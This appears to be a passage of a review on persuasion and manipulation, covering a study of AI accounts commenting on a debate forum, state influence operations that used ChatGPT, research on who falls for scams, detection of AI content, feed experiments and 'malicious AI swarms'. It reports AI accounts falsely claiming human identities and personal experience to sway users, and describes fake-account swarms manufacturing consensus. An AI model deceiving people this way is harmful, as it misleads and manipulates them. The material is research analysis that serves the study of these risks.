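Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them for references to identity, claims to authority and signs of biased reasoning.

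| What the comment contains | Share of comments |
|---|---:|
| Any use of identity | 67% |
| A claim by the AI to have an identity itself | 43% |
| An outside authority, such as a law or a study | 75% |
| Personal experience as authority | 65% |
| An appeal to what people in general believe or expect | 16% |
| The availability heuristic | 44% |
| The representativeness heuristic | 40% |
| Confirmation bias | 24% |

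The availability heuristic means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Jaidka and Ahmed applied this label when a comment used a vivid case as evidence of how common or probable something was. In one comment arguing against leaving politics to the educated, an AI account falsely claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. A similar label, the representativeness heuristic, covers arguments that treat something as likely because it fits a stereotype or makes a good story.

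A language model, Llama 3.3, labelled each comment separately, following written definitions. To check the bias labels, two people reviewed 400 examples, 50 for each of eight biases. They found errors; for instance, the model had applied bias labels to comments that only pointed out somebody else's bias. The researchers clarified the instructions and tested the model again on the same sample. This time it agreed with one reviewer in 94.7% of cases and with the other in 96.0%.

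Jaidka and Ahmed regard these figures as an upper limit because the same examples had guided the corrections. The reviewers were also judging labels the model had already assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree. The identity labels were checked less thoroughly, on 100 cases, and some look doubtful. A comment is supposed to count as "targeting" identity if it refers to a characteristic of the person in the discussion, but one printed example is a general remark about teenagers and another mentions American tourists. So the 67% may include many comments that were not aimed at anyone's identity.

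The paper's abstract singles out confirmation bias as particularly common, but it was the fifth most frequent of the eight biases. A comment that cites a study may be exploiting authority bias or giving evidence. The authority label covers both, so the 75% figure does not measure how often the AI used authority in place of a good reason.

The AI accounts changed some minds. Users of the forum award a "delta" to someone who has changed their view, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. But Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text and did not compare the comments that won deltas with those that didn't. If vivid cases appeared in 44% of both the successful and the unsuccessful comments, they would have no association with success.

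A difference between the two groups would still not prove that the cue worked. People may hold their opinions on some subjects less firmly, and those subjects may also be easier to illustrate with anecdotes. The Zurich researchers could have tested this better by posting one of the 16 replies at random instead of the one the AI judge ranked highest. Similar posts would then have received replies with and without a vivid case, and the researchers could have compared how often each kind earned a delta.

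The labels mostly show what language models produce when another model selects for persuasiveness. Jaidka and Ahmed report that most human counter-arguments on the forum contain no claim to authority, although that comparison comes from earlier studies of other threads. Appeals to general opinion were much rarer than appeals to outside sources. This preference resembles what Hackenburg and colleagues found in their experiments, where facts changed opinions more than social proof did.

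### Influence operations and the audiences they reached

Propagandists also exploit trust in authority, and in one case they seem to have fooled schools. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), Russian operatives claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address of a regional education authority. They posed as an authority in Peru, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), and said they had tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

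A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted.

Authority is the obvious cue here. Schools have to follow many routine instructions from education authorities and would get little done if they questioned each one. Neither news account mentions a deadline or a threat, so the operatives may not have needed urgency. But the claim that the email caused the event comes from reports the operatives wrote to their superiors with ChatGPT, and OpenAI found that in other cases they took credit for things they had not done.

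OpenAI described this operation and an Iranian one in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026. The Russian group also controlled a supposed research centre in Latin America through an invented person called Mia Clark. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre's local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. Much of what the centre published was their own work, which probably made the front more convincing than generated text would have. The operatives used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

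The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But at least one fake journalist posted in an open section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before publication, so an article there is not evidence of whether good prose can persuade an editor.

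The same Iranian operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Similarly, across the campaigns that the operatives described, OpenAI found that false stories in established media appeared to reach more people than fake accounts did. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (June 2026) described accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans from various backgrounds and criticised data centres. According to the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, the result was "basically nothing".

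This does not mean that social proof is weak, because a crowd of fake citizens can influence only people who see it, and these accounts had hardly any audience. A newspaper or a school already has an audience with reason to trust it, so a propagandist who deceives one editor or head teacher can reach many people who would have ignored an unknown account.

However, an impressive name does not guarantee an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel and published a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. Its website claimed links to famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled under experts' names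 were copied from elsewhere. One listed author learned that the site was using her name only when Fortune (2026) contacted her, and others had died before the institute existed.

The campaign used ChatGPT for social media posts, but OpenAI's models had not generated the website's content. The operators had assembled many signs of authority, many of them without AI, yet they still seem to have reached only small audiences. AI makes it easier to write a fluent post under an expert's name, but operators still have to get people to read it.

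Even the figures for successful operations measure attention rather than belief. Two million people may follow an outlet without reading a particular article, and nobody surveyed readers before and after the false stories appeared. OpenAI observed that the Bandera story "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions" between Poles and Ukrainians. That fits Mercier's view that propaganda works best on people already inclined to agree with it, but the Polish politician might have said much the same thing without the story.

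AI companies are also more likely to find careless operators. Linvill points out that the Russians gave themselves away by using ChatGPT to save effort on their internal reports. OpenAI can ban accounts on its own service but cannot see what someone does with a freely available model on a private computer. The operations it exposes may therefore be less skilful and less successful than those that stay hidden.

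## Who is more susceptible, from surveys and detection tests

Scam compounds drop people who keep expressing doubts, so they evidently find some targets easier than others. Researchers have tried to identify the easier targets by sending fake scams, giving quizzes, surveying victims and analysing scammers' records. Most of these studies concern ordinary fraud, so they are only indirect evidence of who would fall for a scam written by AI.

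### Age

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, sent 182 adults aged 18 to 90 two fake phishing emails a day for 30 days, without telling them. Older people were more susceptible, as in earlier trials of this kind. But the score counted how many of three things a person did at least once: open an email, click a link or enter information. Opening an email is usually harmless, so someone who reads all their mail would score higher than someone who ignores most of it, even if neither clicked a link.

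The same people also rated 40 emails, half of them phishing, and the older ones were again worse at telling phishing emails from genuine ones. But in one other laboratory test, older people spotted more phishing emails than younger people, and in another, young adults were more likely to give sensitive information to fake websites. Test scores may also poorly predict how people respond to phishing in their own inboxes. In the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, the correlation between the two was only −0.21, so differences in one account for about 4% of the variation in the other.

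Signal detection theory helps to explain why, because it separates two reasons for missing a scam. Some people cannot tell scams from genuine emails. Others can, but they call an email a scam only when they are very sure. Let $H$ be the share of scams that someone correctly calls scams (the hit rate), and $F$ the share of genuine emails that they wrongly call scams (the false-alarm rate). Then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\left[z(H)+z(F)\right]$$

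where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first number, $d'$, measures discrimination and is 0 for someone who guesses. The second, $c$, measures bias and is positive for someone who leans towards answering "genuine". Suppose two invented people, Anna and Ben, each judge 100 scams and 100 genuine emails.

| | Scams caught | Genuine emails wrongly flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
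|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Ben | 60 | 5 | 1.90 | 0.70 |

Anna and Ben each miss 40 scams, Anna because she can barely tell scams from genuine emails and Ben because he tends to assume emails are genuine. If each became suspicious enough to catch 83 scams, Anna would wrongly flag 67 genuine emails and Ben would wrongly flag 17.

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) gave 24 emails to 106 students with an average age of 20 and 108 older people with an average age of 70. Both groups caught about 71% of the scams. The students wrongly flagged about 37% of the genuine emails and the older people about 41%. These percentages give a $d'$ of about 0.9 for the students and 0.8 for the older people, and a $c$ slightly below zero for both.

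Both groups therefore leaned a little towards answering "scam", probably because the quiz put them on alert. Older people could do as well as students in a quiz and still click more at home if they are slower to become suspicious without a prompt. The older participants also came from an online platform for paid studies, so they were probably more comfortable with computers than most 70-year-olds.

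The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) describes databases that American postal inspectors seized from two fake lotteries and two fake psychic services, which depend on neither quizzes nor victims' memories. The databases list 1.38 million people who sent money between 1999 and 2018. Among those who had given a date of birth, the average age at the first payment was 61. People in their 80s made up fewer than 15% of the victims but lost nearly 30% of the money. Victims in their 70s and 80s were 9% more likely to pay again than victims in their 50s, while those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely.

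But the databases don't include letters that nobody answered. If scammers sent twice as many letters to people in their 70s as to people in their 30s, and both groups replied equally often, the older group would have twice as many victims without being any easier to fool. Psychic scams sent by post may also appeal to a different generation than fake job offers on social media.

The review *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* cites a 2017 American survey in which people aged 35 to 54 were the most likely to report fraud. AARP (2026), an organisation for people over 50, surveyed 1,696 American adults, and 41% of those aged 50 and over said they had been victims, compared with 35% of younger adults. But the question seems to cover a person's whole life, and older people have had more years to encounter a scammer.

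Victims may also fail to report fraud. *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 823 people aged 60 and over at addresses from which postal inspectors had intercepted payments to scammers. More than a third reported no fraud in the past year. Some had probably forgotten, felt ashamed or still believed the prize was real. But another member of the household may have sent the money, some payments may have been more than a year old, and the inspectors had returned the money.

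Older people tend to lose more when they lose money to fraud. According to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, the median loss reported by people aged 80 and over in 2024 exceeded $1,600, much more than younger adults reported. Total losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, largely because of losses above $100,000. Few 25-year-olds have that much to lose, so these figures reflect differences in savings more than differences in gullibility.

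### Loneliness, money worries and self-control

DeLiema and colleagues also estimated how the number of frauds that people reported varied with their circumstances and habits.

| Characteristic | Difference in frauds reported | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loneliness, per point on a scale from 1 to 3 | +46% | 28% to 67% |
| Unlikely to find $2,000 in an emergency | +30% | 5% to 61% |
| Buys lottery tickets and scratch cards, compared with neither | +50% | 23% to 82% |
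| Willingness to take financial risks, per point on a scale from 1 to 5 | +14% | 7% to 22% |
| Aged 80 or over, compared with 60 to 69 | +6% | −17% to 35% |

The survey took place after the frauds, so some people may have been lonely or short of money because a scammer had robbed them. The link with loneliness also depends on how researchers count fraud. In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents* (2024), the same team compared victims' answers with the postal inspectors' records. Loneliness predicted how many frauds people reported but not how many the inspectors had recorded. Buying lottery tickets and willingness to take financial risks predicted both. People with less social contact had more recorded incidents, so isolation may matter even if feeling lonely doesn't.

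Loneliness also made no detectable difference in the email quiz by Alberts and colleagues, or in an experiment with fake phone calls. It could still matter greatly in romance-baiting scams, which offer companionship, unlike an email about an account or a call from an official. Researchers could test this by measuring loneliness before an experiment like the week of texting and then recording who agrees to the request.

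In an experiment reported in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) phoned 644 older people around Chicago, whose average age was 86. The callers claimed to represent an invented agency that protected retirement benefits. Of the 203 who answered or called back, 97 were sceptical and 106 went along with the caller. Nearly three-quarters of the 106 gave away personal information.

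Fourteen percent of those who went along had dementia, compared with 4% of the sceptics. Those who went along also scored lower on a test of financial literacy (73% versus 80%) and knew less about scams. When the researchers excluded everyone with dementia, only the difference in scam awareness remained statistically significant. Cognitive decline therefore seems to raise the risk, but many victims have no dementia. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report that poor working memory made older people more susceptible only if they carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. That finding is fragile, since only 46 people carried the variant and working memory was one of seven abilities tested.

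Surveys fairly consistently link impulsivity to susceptibility to scams, including one of more than 6,000 Dutch people in *The Scammers’ Psychological Warfare*. In *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, 409 defrauded Chinese students reported poorer self-control and more gullibility than 409 others. However, they answered after the fraud, and losing money may well have led them to describe themselves as gullible. The researchers also excluded 199 of the 608 people who reported fraud, because those 199 failed attention checks. This probably removed some of the least careful victims.

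### Education, intelligence and confidence

Education does not make people safe from scams. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* describes a European survey of nearly 30,000 people in which the more educated were more likely to have experienced fraud. Other studies found that less educated people were more willing to answer a fake lottery letter. Educated people tend to have more money, so scammers have more reason to pursue them. The phone experiment avoids this difference in targeting because everyone received the same calls. Those who went along averaged 16.4 years of education and the sceptics averaged 15.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

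Intelligence may help more when people can work out the answer for themselves. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people with higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) deferred less to the AI assistant. But people can't work out by reasoning alone whether a government agency they have never heard of exists, so they need to know something about scams or check.

People's confidence is a poor guide to their skill at spotting scams. Alberts and colleagues found that how well people expected to spot scams did not help predict how well they did. Kazamia, Culnane and colleagues (2025), in *Phish and Tips*, also found a gap between older adults' confidence and their ability to spot phishing. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) offers the plausible hypothesis that people remember the fake images they caught and never learn about the ones that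 fooled them. It is less clear whether overconfidence makes people more likely to be defrauded. An overconfident person may check less, but someone who confidently deletes every unexpected message is fairly safe.

Scammers' records suggest that people are not equally vulnerable. The 1.38 million victims made an average of about 8.6 payments. If they had all paid at the same underlying rate, about one in 4,000 would have made more than 20 payments by chance. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2024), in *Using scammers' data to estimate the impact and importance*, found that 8.8%, or about one in 11, had done so. This group supplied 62% of the scammers' revenue.

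Some of these repeat victims may be unusually trusting, and others may have kept paying because of sunk cost. Scammers may also have written more often to people who had already paid. The records cannot separate these explanations without a count of the letters sent. Vulnerability can also change from day to day. In a commentary quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, Stanley and Smith want researchers to study "exploitable moments" rather than fixed types of people. A careful person can be vulnerable when a fake delivery notice arrives while they are waiting for a parcel, but some people probably have many more such moments than others.

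### Trust in AI and knowledge of it

People who know a lot about AI might trust it less because they have seen it fail, or more because they use it every day and find it useful. People who trust AI more also seem to be more influenced by it. In Shaw and Nave's study, they deferred to it more, and in the experiment with compromised office agents, they were more likely to miss attacks.

The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people is weaker. Fisher and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were less influenced by politically slanted models, but the correlation was weak. People who know about AI may also differ in age, education or interest in the task. To find out whether knowledge lowers trust or influence, researchers would have to teach a random half of their participants about AI, then compare how much each half trusted the models and was influenced by them.

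General lessons about AI may well do little to reduce its influence on people. In the Cornell writing experiments, even a more specific warning, that the assistant was biased, did not help.

### Telling AI from human

Frequent use seems to help people recognise AI writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who used LLMs daily for writing identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific clues. Most people do no better than chance. In six experiments, 4,600 participants correctly classified 50% to 52% of short self-introductions written by people or by AI posing as people. For poetry, accuracy was 46.6%.

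Accuracy near 50% can hide a strong bias. Someone who calls 90% of AI texts and 94% of human texts "human" has a hit rate of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 6% and an accuracy of 52%. Someone who divides their answers more evenly could have the same accuracy. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) measured this bias for social media posts and found that people tended to answer "human". They were least accurate on text alone and most accurate on posts that combined text with pictures, where a mismatch between the two often revealed the AI.

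Research on images has found similar results. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that people are often only modestly accurate at detecting synthetic media, and sometimes close to chance when the quality is high. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy fell substantially for images from more advanced models. Results from older generators may therefore overstate how well people can detect synthetic images now.

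People also have trouble detecting AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes experiments by Barrington and colleagues (2025) in which people judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly identified whether a voice was real or AI-generated about 60% of the time.

In the experiment with scam-call openings, most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, and accuracy was 37.5%. A general lean towards "human" cannot explain this, because it would have made listeners better at recognising the human clips. Bhatti and colleagues report a $d'$ of about zero, but with equal numbers of AI and human clips that would mean 50% accuracy. If the errors were evenly spread, 37.5% accuracy gives a $d'$ of about −0.6. The listeners could therefore hear some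 difference, perhaps a peculiarity of the recordings, but drew the wrong conclusion from it, often with moderate or high confidence.

People can do better when they are able to ask questions. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such tests, includes a study in which people were about 85% accurate at judging whether a chat partner was an AI. But people taking a test know what to look for, whereas participants in the week of texting did not learn until the end that one partner was an AI.

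People who can recognise AI text can't necessarily recognise fraud or falsehood. AI authorship, like polished writing, is no evidence of fraud if honest businesses and scammers use AI equally often. Someone who rejects all AI text will discard real messages and still believe a human liar. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, people were more receptive to human-made posts than to AI-made ones, whether the human-made posts were real or fake.

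Detecting AI should protect people most when a scam depends on the other party being a particular human, such as a lover or a grandson in trouble. It should matter much less when a chatbot is giving advice or arguing about a tax. Voters in the election experiments and readers of sycophantic replies changed their views even when they knew an AI was involved.

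## What research on social media manipulation found, and how chatbots compare

Before chatbots, the fear that technology could change opinions on a large scale mostly concerned feeds, the streams of posts that Facebook, Twitter and other social media choose for each user. Feeds can exploit many of the same biases as chatbots. Researchers have tested some of these biases on millions of social media users who had not signed up for a study and were free to ignore what they saw, an advantage that chatbot experiments rarely have.

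### Friends' votes and friends' moods

The largest test of social proof took place on 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes how Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote. The message had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked the button, and the faces of up to six friends who had done so. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

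The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with faces than among those who saw no message (95% interval about 0.06 to 0.72). The message without faces made no difference (0.00 points), but this estimate is less certain because both comparison groups were small.

Both versions of the message included the count of other users who had voted. Strangers' votes therefore seem to have had little influence, while friends' faces had some. But the faces may have worked for reasons other than social proof, such as by drawing attention to the message or reminding people that their friends would see whether they had clicked the button.

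The message also seems to have influenced people whose friends received it. For each close friend who saw it, a person was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, while messages to other Facebook friends had no detectable effect. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. The second estimate is uncertain, because chance alone would often have produced per-friend effects of up to 0.174 points. However, Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017).

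Facebook also tested whether emotions spread through its feed. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a one-week experiment on 689,003 people. Facebook hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, and hid a similar number of posts at random from control groups. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and slightly more negative words. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

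The largest of these differences was 0.02 standard deviations. If word use followed a bell curve, the average person in the higher-scoring group would score above 50.8% of the other group. Word counts also cannot show that anyone felt different, since people may copy the tone of what they read. The experiment is better known for the treatment of its subjects. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

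### Headlines that people have seen before

A feed can easily show people the same claim many times, so the illusory truth effect should matter there. *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) tested this by showing 949 people six real and six fabricated political headlines laid out like Facebook posts. About a minute later, they rated the accuracy of those 12 headlines and 12 new ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

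People rated fabricated headlines 1.77 for accuracy on average if they had seen them before and 1.65 if they had not, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Repetition nearly doubled the number of people whose average rating was on the accurate side of the scale, from 38 to 73, but more than 90% of participants still leaned towards disbelief.

Repetition also had a smaller effect when the researchers counted only headlines that people did not recognise. This supports processing fluency as an explanation, because people who don't remember a headline can't be relying on a memory of where they saw it. In another experiment, 566 participants came back a week later. Fabricated headlines then scored 1.60 if they were new, 1.66 if people had seen them once and 1.70 if they had seen them twice. Repetition had no effect on completely absurd statements such as "The earth is a perfect square".

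The fabricated headlines also scored 0.19 points higher when they suited a person's politics, a larger difference than the 0.12 points that one repetition added. That is consistent with confirmation bias, but researchers cannot randomly assign people's politics. A Democrat may also have sensible reasons, such as what else they know about a politician, for finding one story more plausible than another.

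Believing a headline does not necessarily change what people do. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* reports that false anti-vaccine headlines seemed 0.33 standard deviations more accurate after several exposures than after one. But the extra exposures had no corresponding effect on whether people intended to get vaccinated.

### Advertisements matched to personality

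Microtargeting, in which advertisers tailor messages to individuals or small groups, was probably the most feared kind of social media persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* points out that microtargeting depends on people responding differently to the same message, and that how much they do is disputed in earlier research.

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested personality-targeted advertising in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers guessed users' personalities from the pages those users had liked. For example, liking "Stargate" suggested introversion. In the first campaign, women saw a beauty retailer's advertisements, which were designed for either extraverts or introverts. Women whose advertisement matched their supposed personality were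 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women whose advertisement didn't, although they were no more likely to click.

However, there were only 390 purchases among 3.1 million women. The counts imply about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women who saw a matching advertisement instead of a mismatched one. An advertiser may find that worthwhile, but it does not mean that knowing someone's personality lets an advertiser control what they buy.

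*Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (Eckles, Gordon and Johnson, 2018) argues that the campaigns did not adequately control for other differences between the people who saw each ad. The researchers who ran the campaigns chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system decided which members of an audience saw which ad. If the system showed each ad to the people most likely to respond to it, the matched and mismatched groups would have differed from the start.

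The second campaign, for a crossword app, compared people with high and low "openness", a preference for novelty over convention.

| Audience | Advertisement | People reached | Installed the app |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Low openness | Matched | 18,210 | 0.96% |
| Low openness | Mismatched | 8,926 | 0.41% |
| High openness | Matched | 29,277 | 0.48% |
| High openness | Mismatched | 27,763 | 0.54% |

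Matching helped only with the low-openness audience, where the matched advertisement reached twice as many people as the mismatched one. An even random split would not have produced such unequal groups. Unequal spending could explain the difference in size, but Facebook's system may also have found better prospects for one advertisement than for the other.

The third campaign replaced a game company's usual text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a gentler one for an introverted audience, and the installation rate rose from 0.32% to 0.37%. Part of the increase may have occurred because the new text was better advertising for everyone, but Matz and colleagues report evidence that this does not explain all of it.

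### What Cambridge Analytica sold

Similar methods became famous through Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that closed in 2018. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes how the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at exploiting voters' psychological vulnerabilities to sway them.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), gave a much less impressive account of Cambridge Analytica's methods in a letter to Parliament. The academic Aleksandr Kogan had built a Facebook personality quiz that about 300,000 people used. The app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that it gathered data on up to 87 million people in total. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on about 30 million American voters this way and combined it with commercial data and voter files.

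The company had advertised "over 5,000 data points" on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. It built its models mainly with free, widely used software. The ICO expected the predictions to be much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to train the models. Some of the company's own staff doubted the predictions and worried about what its leaders were telling the public.

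*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also says the company was involved in the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit, but the ICO found no involvement in the referendum beyond early enquiries and a limited analysis of party membership data. The confusion may come from Vote Leave's use of AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that had worked closely with Cambridge Analytica's parent company.

Personal data was misused, and the ICO fined Facebook £500,000. But the ICO investigated how organisations handled data, not whether their advertisements changed votes, and it could not establish which of Kogan's data Cambridge Analytica had used in any particular campaign. Much of Cambridge Analytica's reputation for persuasion therefore came from its own sales claims. Personality targeting may still help a little in politics. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive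 advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched people's personalities.

### Russian posts in the 2016 election

There was also alarm about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose employees posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts that appeared in their feeds. They estimate that the agency's posts could have reached 32 million Americans.

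Most of those people would have seen very few Russian posts, because 1% of users received 70% of them and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Most of these readers probably supported Trump already, so the posts could do little to win him their votes.

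Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing these posts and changes in people's opinions, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation. Their best estimate for voting was a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump (90% interval −1.15 to 0.78).

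This is good evidence against a large effect, but it does not rule out a small one. Trump won Michigan by about 0.2 percentage points, which is well inside the interval. The researchers also could not assign the posts at random, so they could have missed a real effect if the people who saw the posts would otherwise have moved slightly towards Clinton.

### Changing what the feed shows

Researchers can get around that problem by changing people's feeds at random. In one of the Facebook experiments during the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues showed people less reshared content. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), this did not make their opinions less polarised.

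Some later experiments did change polarisation. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a study that used a browser extension to rearrange feeds without the platform's help. Affective polarisation (dislike of the other side) rose when the extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party higher in the feed, and fell when it moved them lower. In the paper's own experiment, audiences became more polarised and chose more extreme content when a ranking system both personalised results and rewarded engagement. The experiment tested the two features together, so it does not show how much each contributed.

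In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), 9,386 adults installed an extension that worked on Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit. They saw either their usual feed or one of five alternatives, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. The alternatives reduced polarisation and changed how positive people's experiences were and how long they spent on the platforms. Most other preregistered outcomes, which included political knowledge and support for partisan violence, showed no significant effect.

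These results don't necessarily contradict the 2020 experiment. Reshared posts include holiday photographs and ordinary news, so removing some of them is a less precise change than moving hostile posts. None of these experiments shows what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because participants' friends kept their usual feeds and so went on posting and replying much as before.

### The same biases in a feed and in a conversation

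The biases with the strongest evidence differ between social media and chatbots. The ratings in this table reflect both what experiments found and how directly they tested each cue.

| Bias or technique | Cue in a feed | Evidence in feeds | Cue in a conversation | Evidence in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same claim in several posts | Good for small rises in belief, weak for behaviour | A claim restated over several turns | Little tested |
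| Social proof | Friends' faces, likes and shares | Good for friends and voting, weak for strangers | Being told that most people agree | Fairly good that facts work better |
| Group identity | Posts hostile to the other side | Moderate for dislike of opponents | An AI that claims to share the user's identity | Common on Reddit, effect unknown |
| Authority bias | Titles, logos and large followings | Little tested | Expert tone and apparent objectivity | Indirect, since content usually varies too |
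| Liking and reciprocity | Follows and friendly replies | Little tested | Warmth, favours and attention | Mixed: more trust, but rarely more influence |
| Confirmation bias | Stories that suit the reader's politics | Consistent, but not a randomised test | Agreement and one-sided examples | Good for certainty and feeling in the right |
| Personal targeting | Advertisements matched to personality | Disputed | Arguments matched to personal details | Good that it adds little to political arguments |
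| Tailored rebuttal | Replies in a comment thread | Little tested | Answers to a person's own objections | Good that dialogue changes minds, unclear why |

Social media feeds are better suited than chatbots to exploiting repetition, social proof and group identity because many people appear in them. A reader can see the same claim from a cousin and then a newspaper, and can see who else believes it. A chatbot can only report that other people agree, and a user would probably notice if it made the same point every day. Group settings can also make people's opinions more extreme. *Opinion dynamics* describes experiments in which this happened after people talked in like-minded groups, and their dislike of opponents also grew. Mixed groups reduced that dislike.

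A chatbot has more opportunity than an advertisement to appear expert, encourage reciprocity and express agreement. It can also ask why someone disagrees and respond to their reasons, which an advertisement cannot do. Such a response need not exploit a bias, and chatbots' large effects on opinions seem to come more from the facts they present than from friendliness or flattery. Experiments on social media feeds often changed a single cue and found small effects, whereas chatbot experiments usually change a whole conversation and find larger ones. Changing so much at once makes it harder to tell which bias matters.

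### Crowds of AI accounts

An operator can combine social media manipulation with chatbots by running many fake accounts that can hold conversations. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts often revealed themselves by posting the same text at the same time.

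Schroeder and colleagues worry most about "synthetic consensus", in which accounts that seem unrelated spread the same view across different communities. Social proof is informative only if people judge independently. Suppose each of $n$ independent commenters is $r$ times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. Their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by

$$r^n$$

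If we assume for illustration that $r$ is 2, five independent endorsements multiply the odds that the claim is true by 32. If one operator runs all five accounts and would promote the claim whether or not it was true, the endorsements should leave the odds unchanged. The reader's rule is sensible, but it depends on the endorsements being independent, which the reader can't check.

The 2010 voting experiment gives some reason to doubt that such crowds would be very influential, since the count of strangers' votes had no detectable effect and a swarm's accounts begin as strangers. They might become something closer to friends, as the AI partner in the week of texting did, but participants in that study had agreed to text it every day. Operators would also have to get people to notice the accounts, and the fake Americans in the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign went mostly unnoticed.

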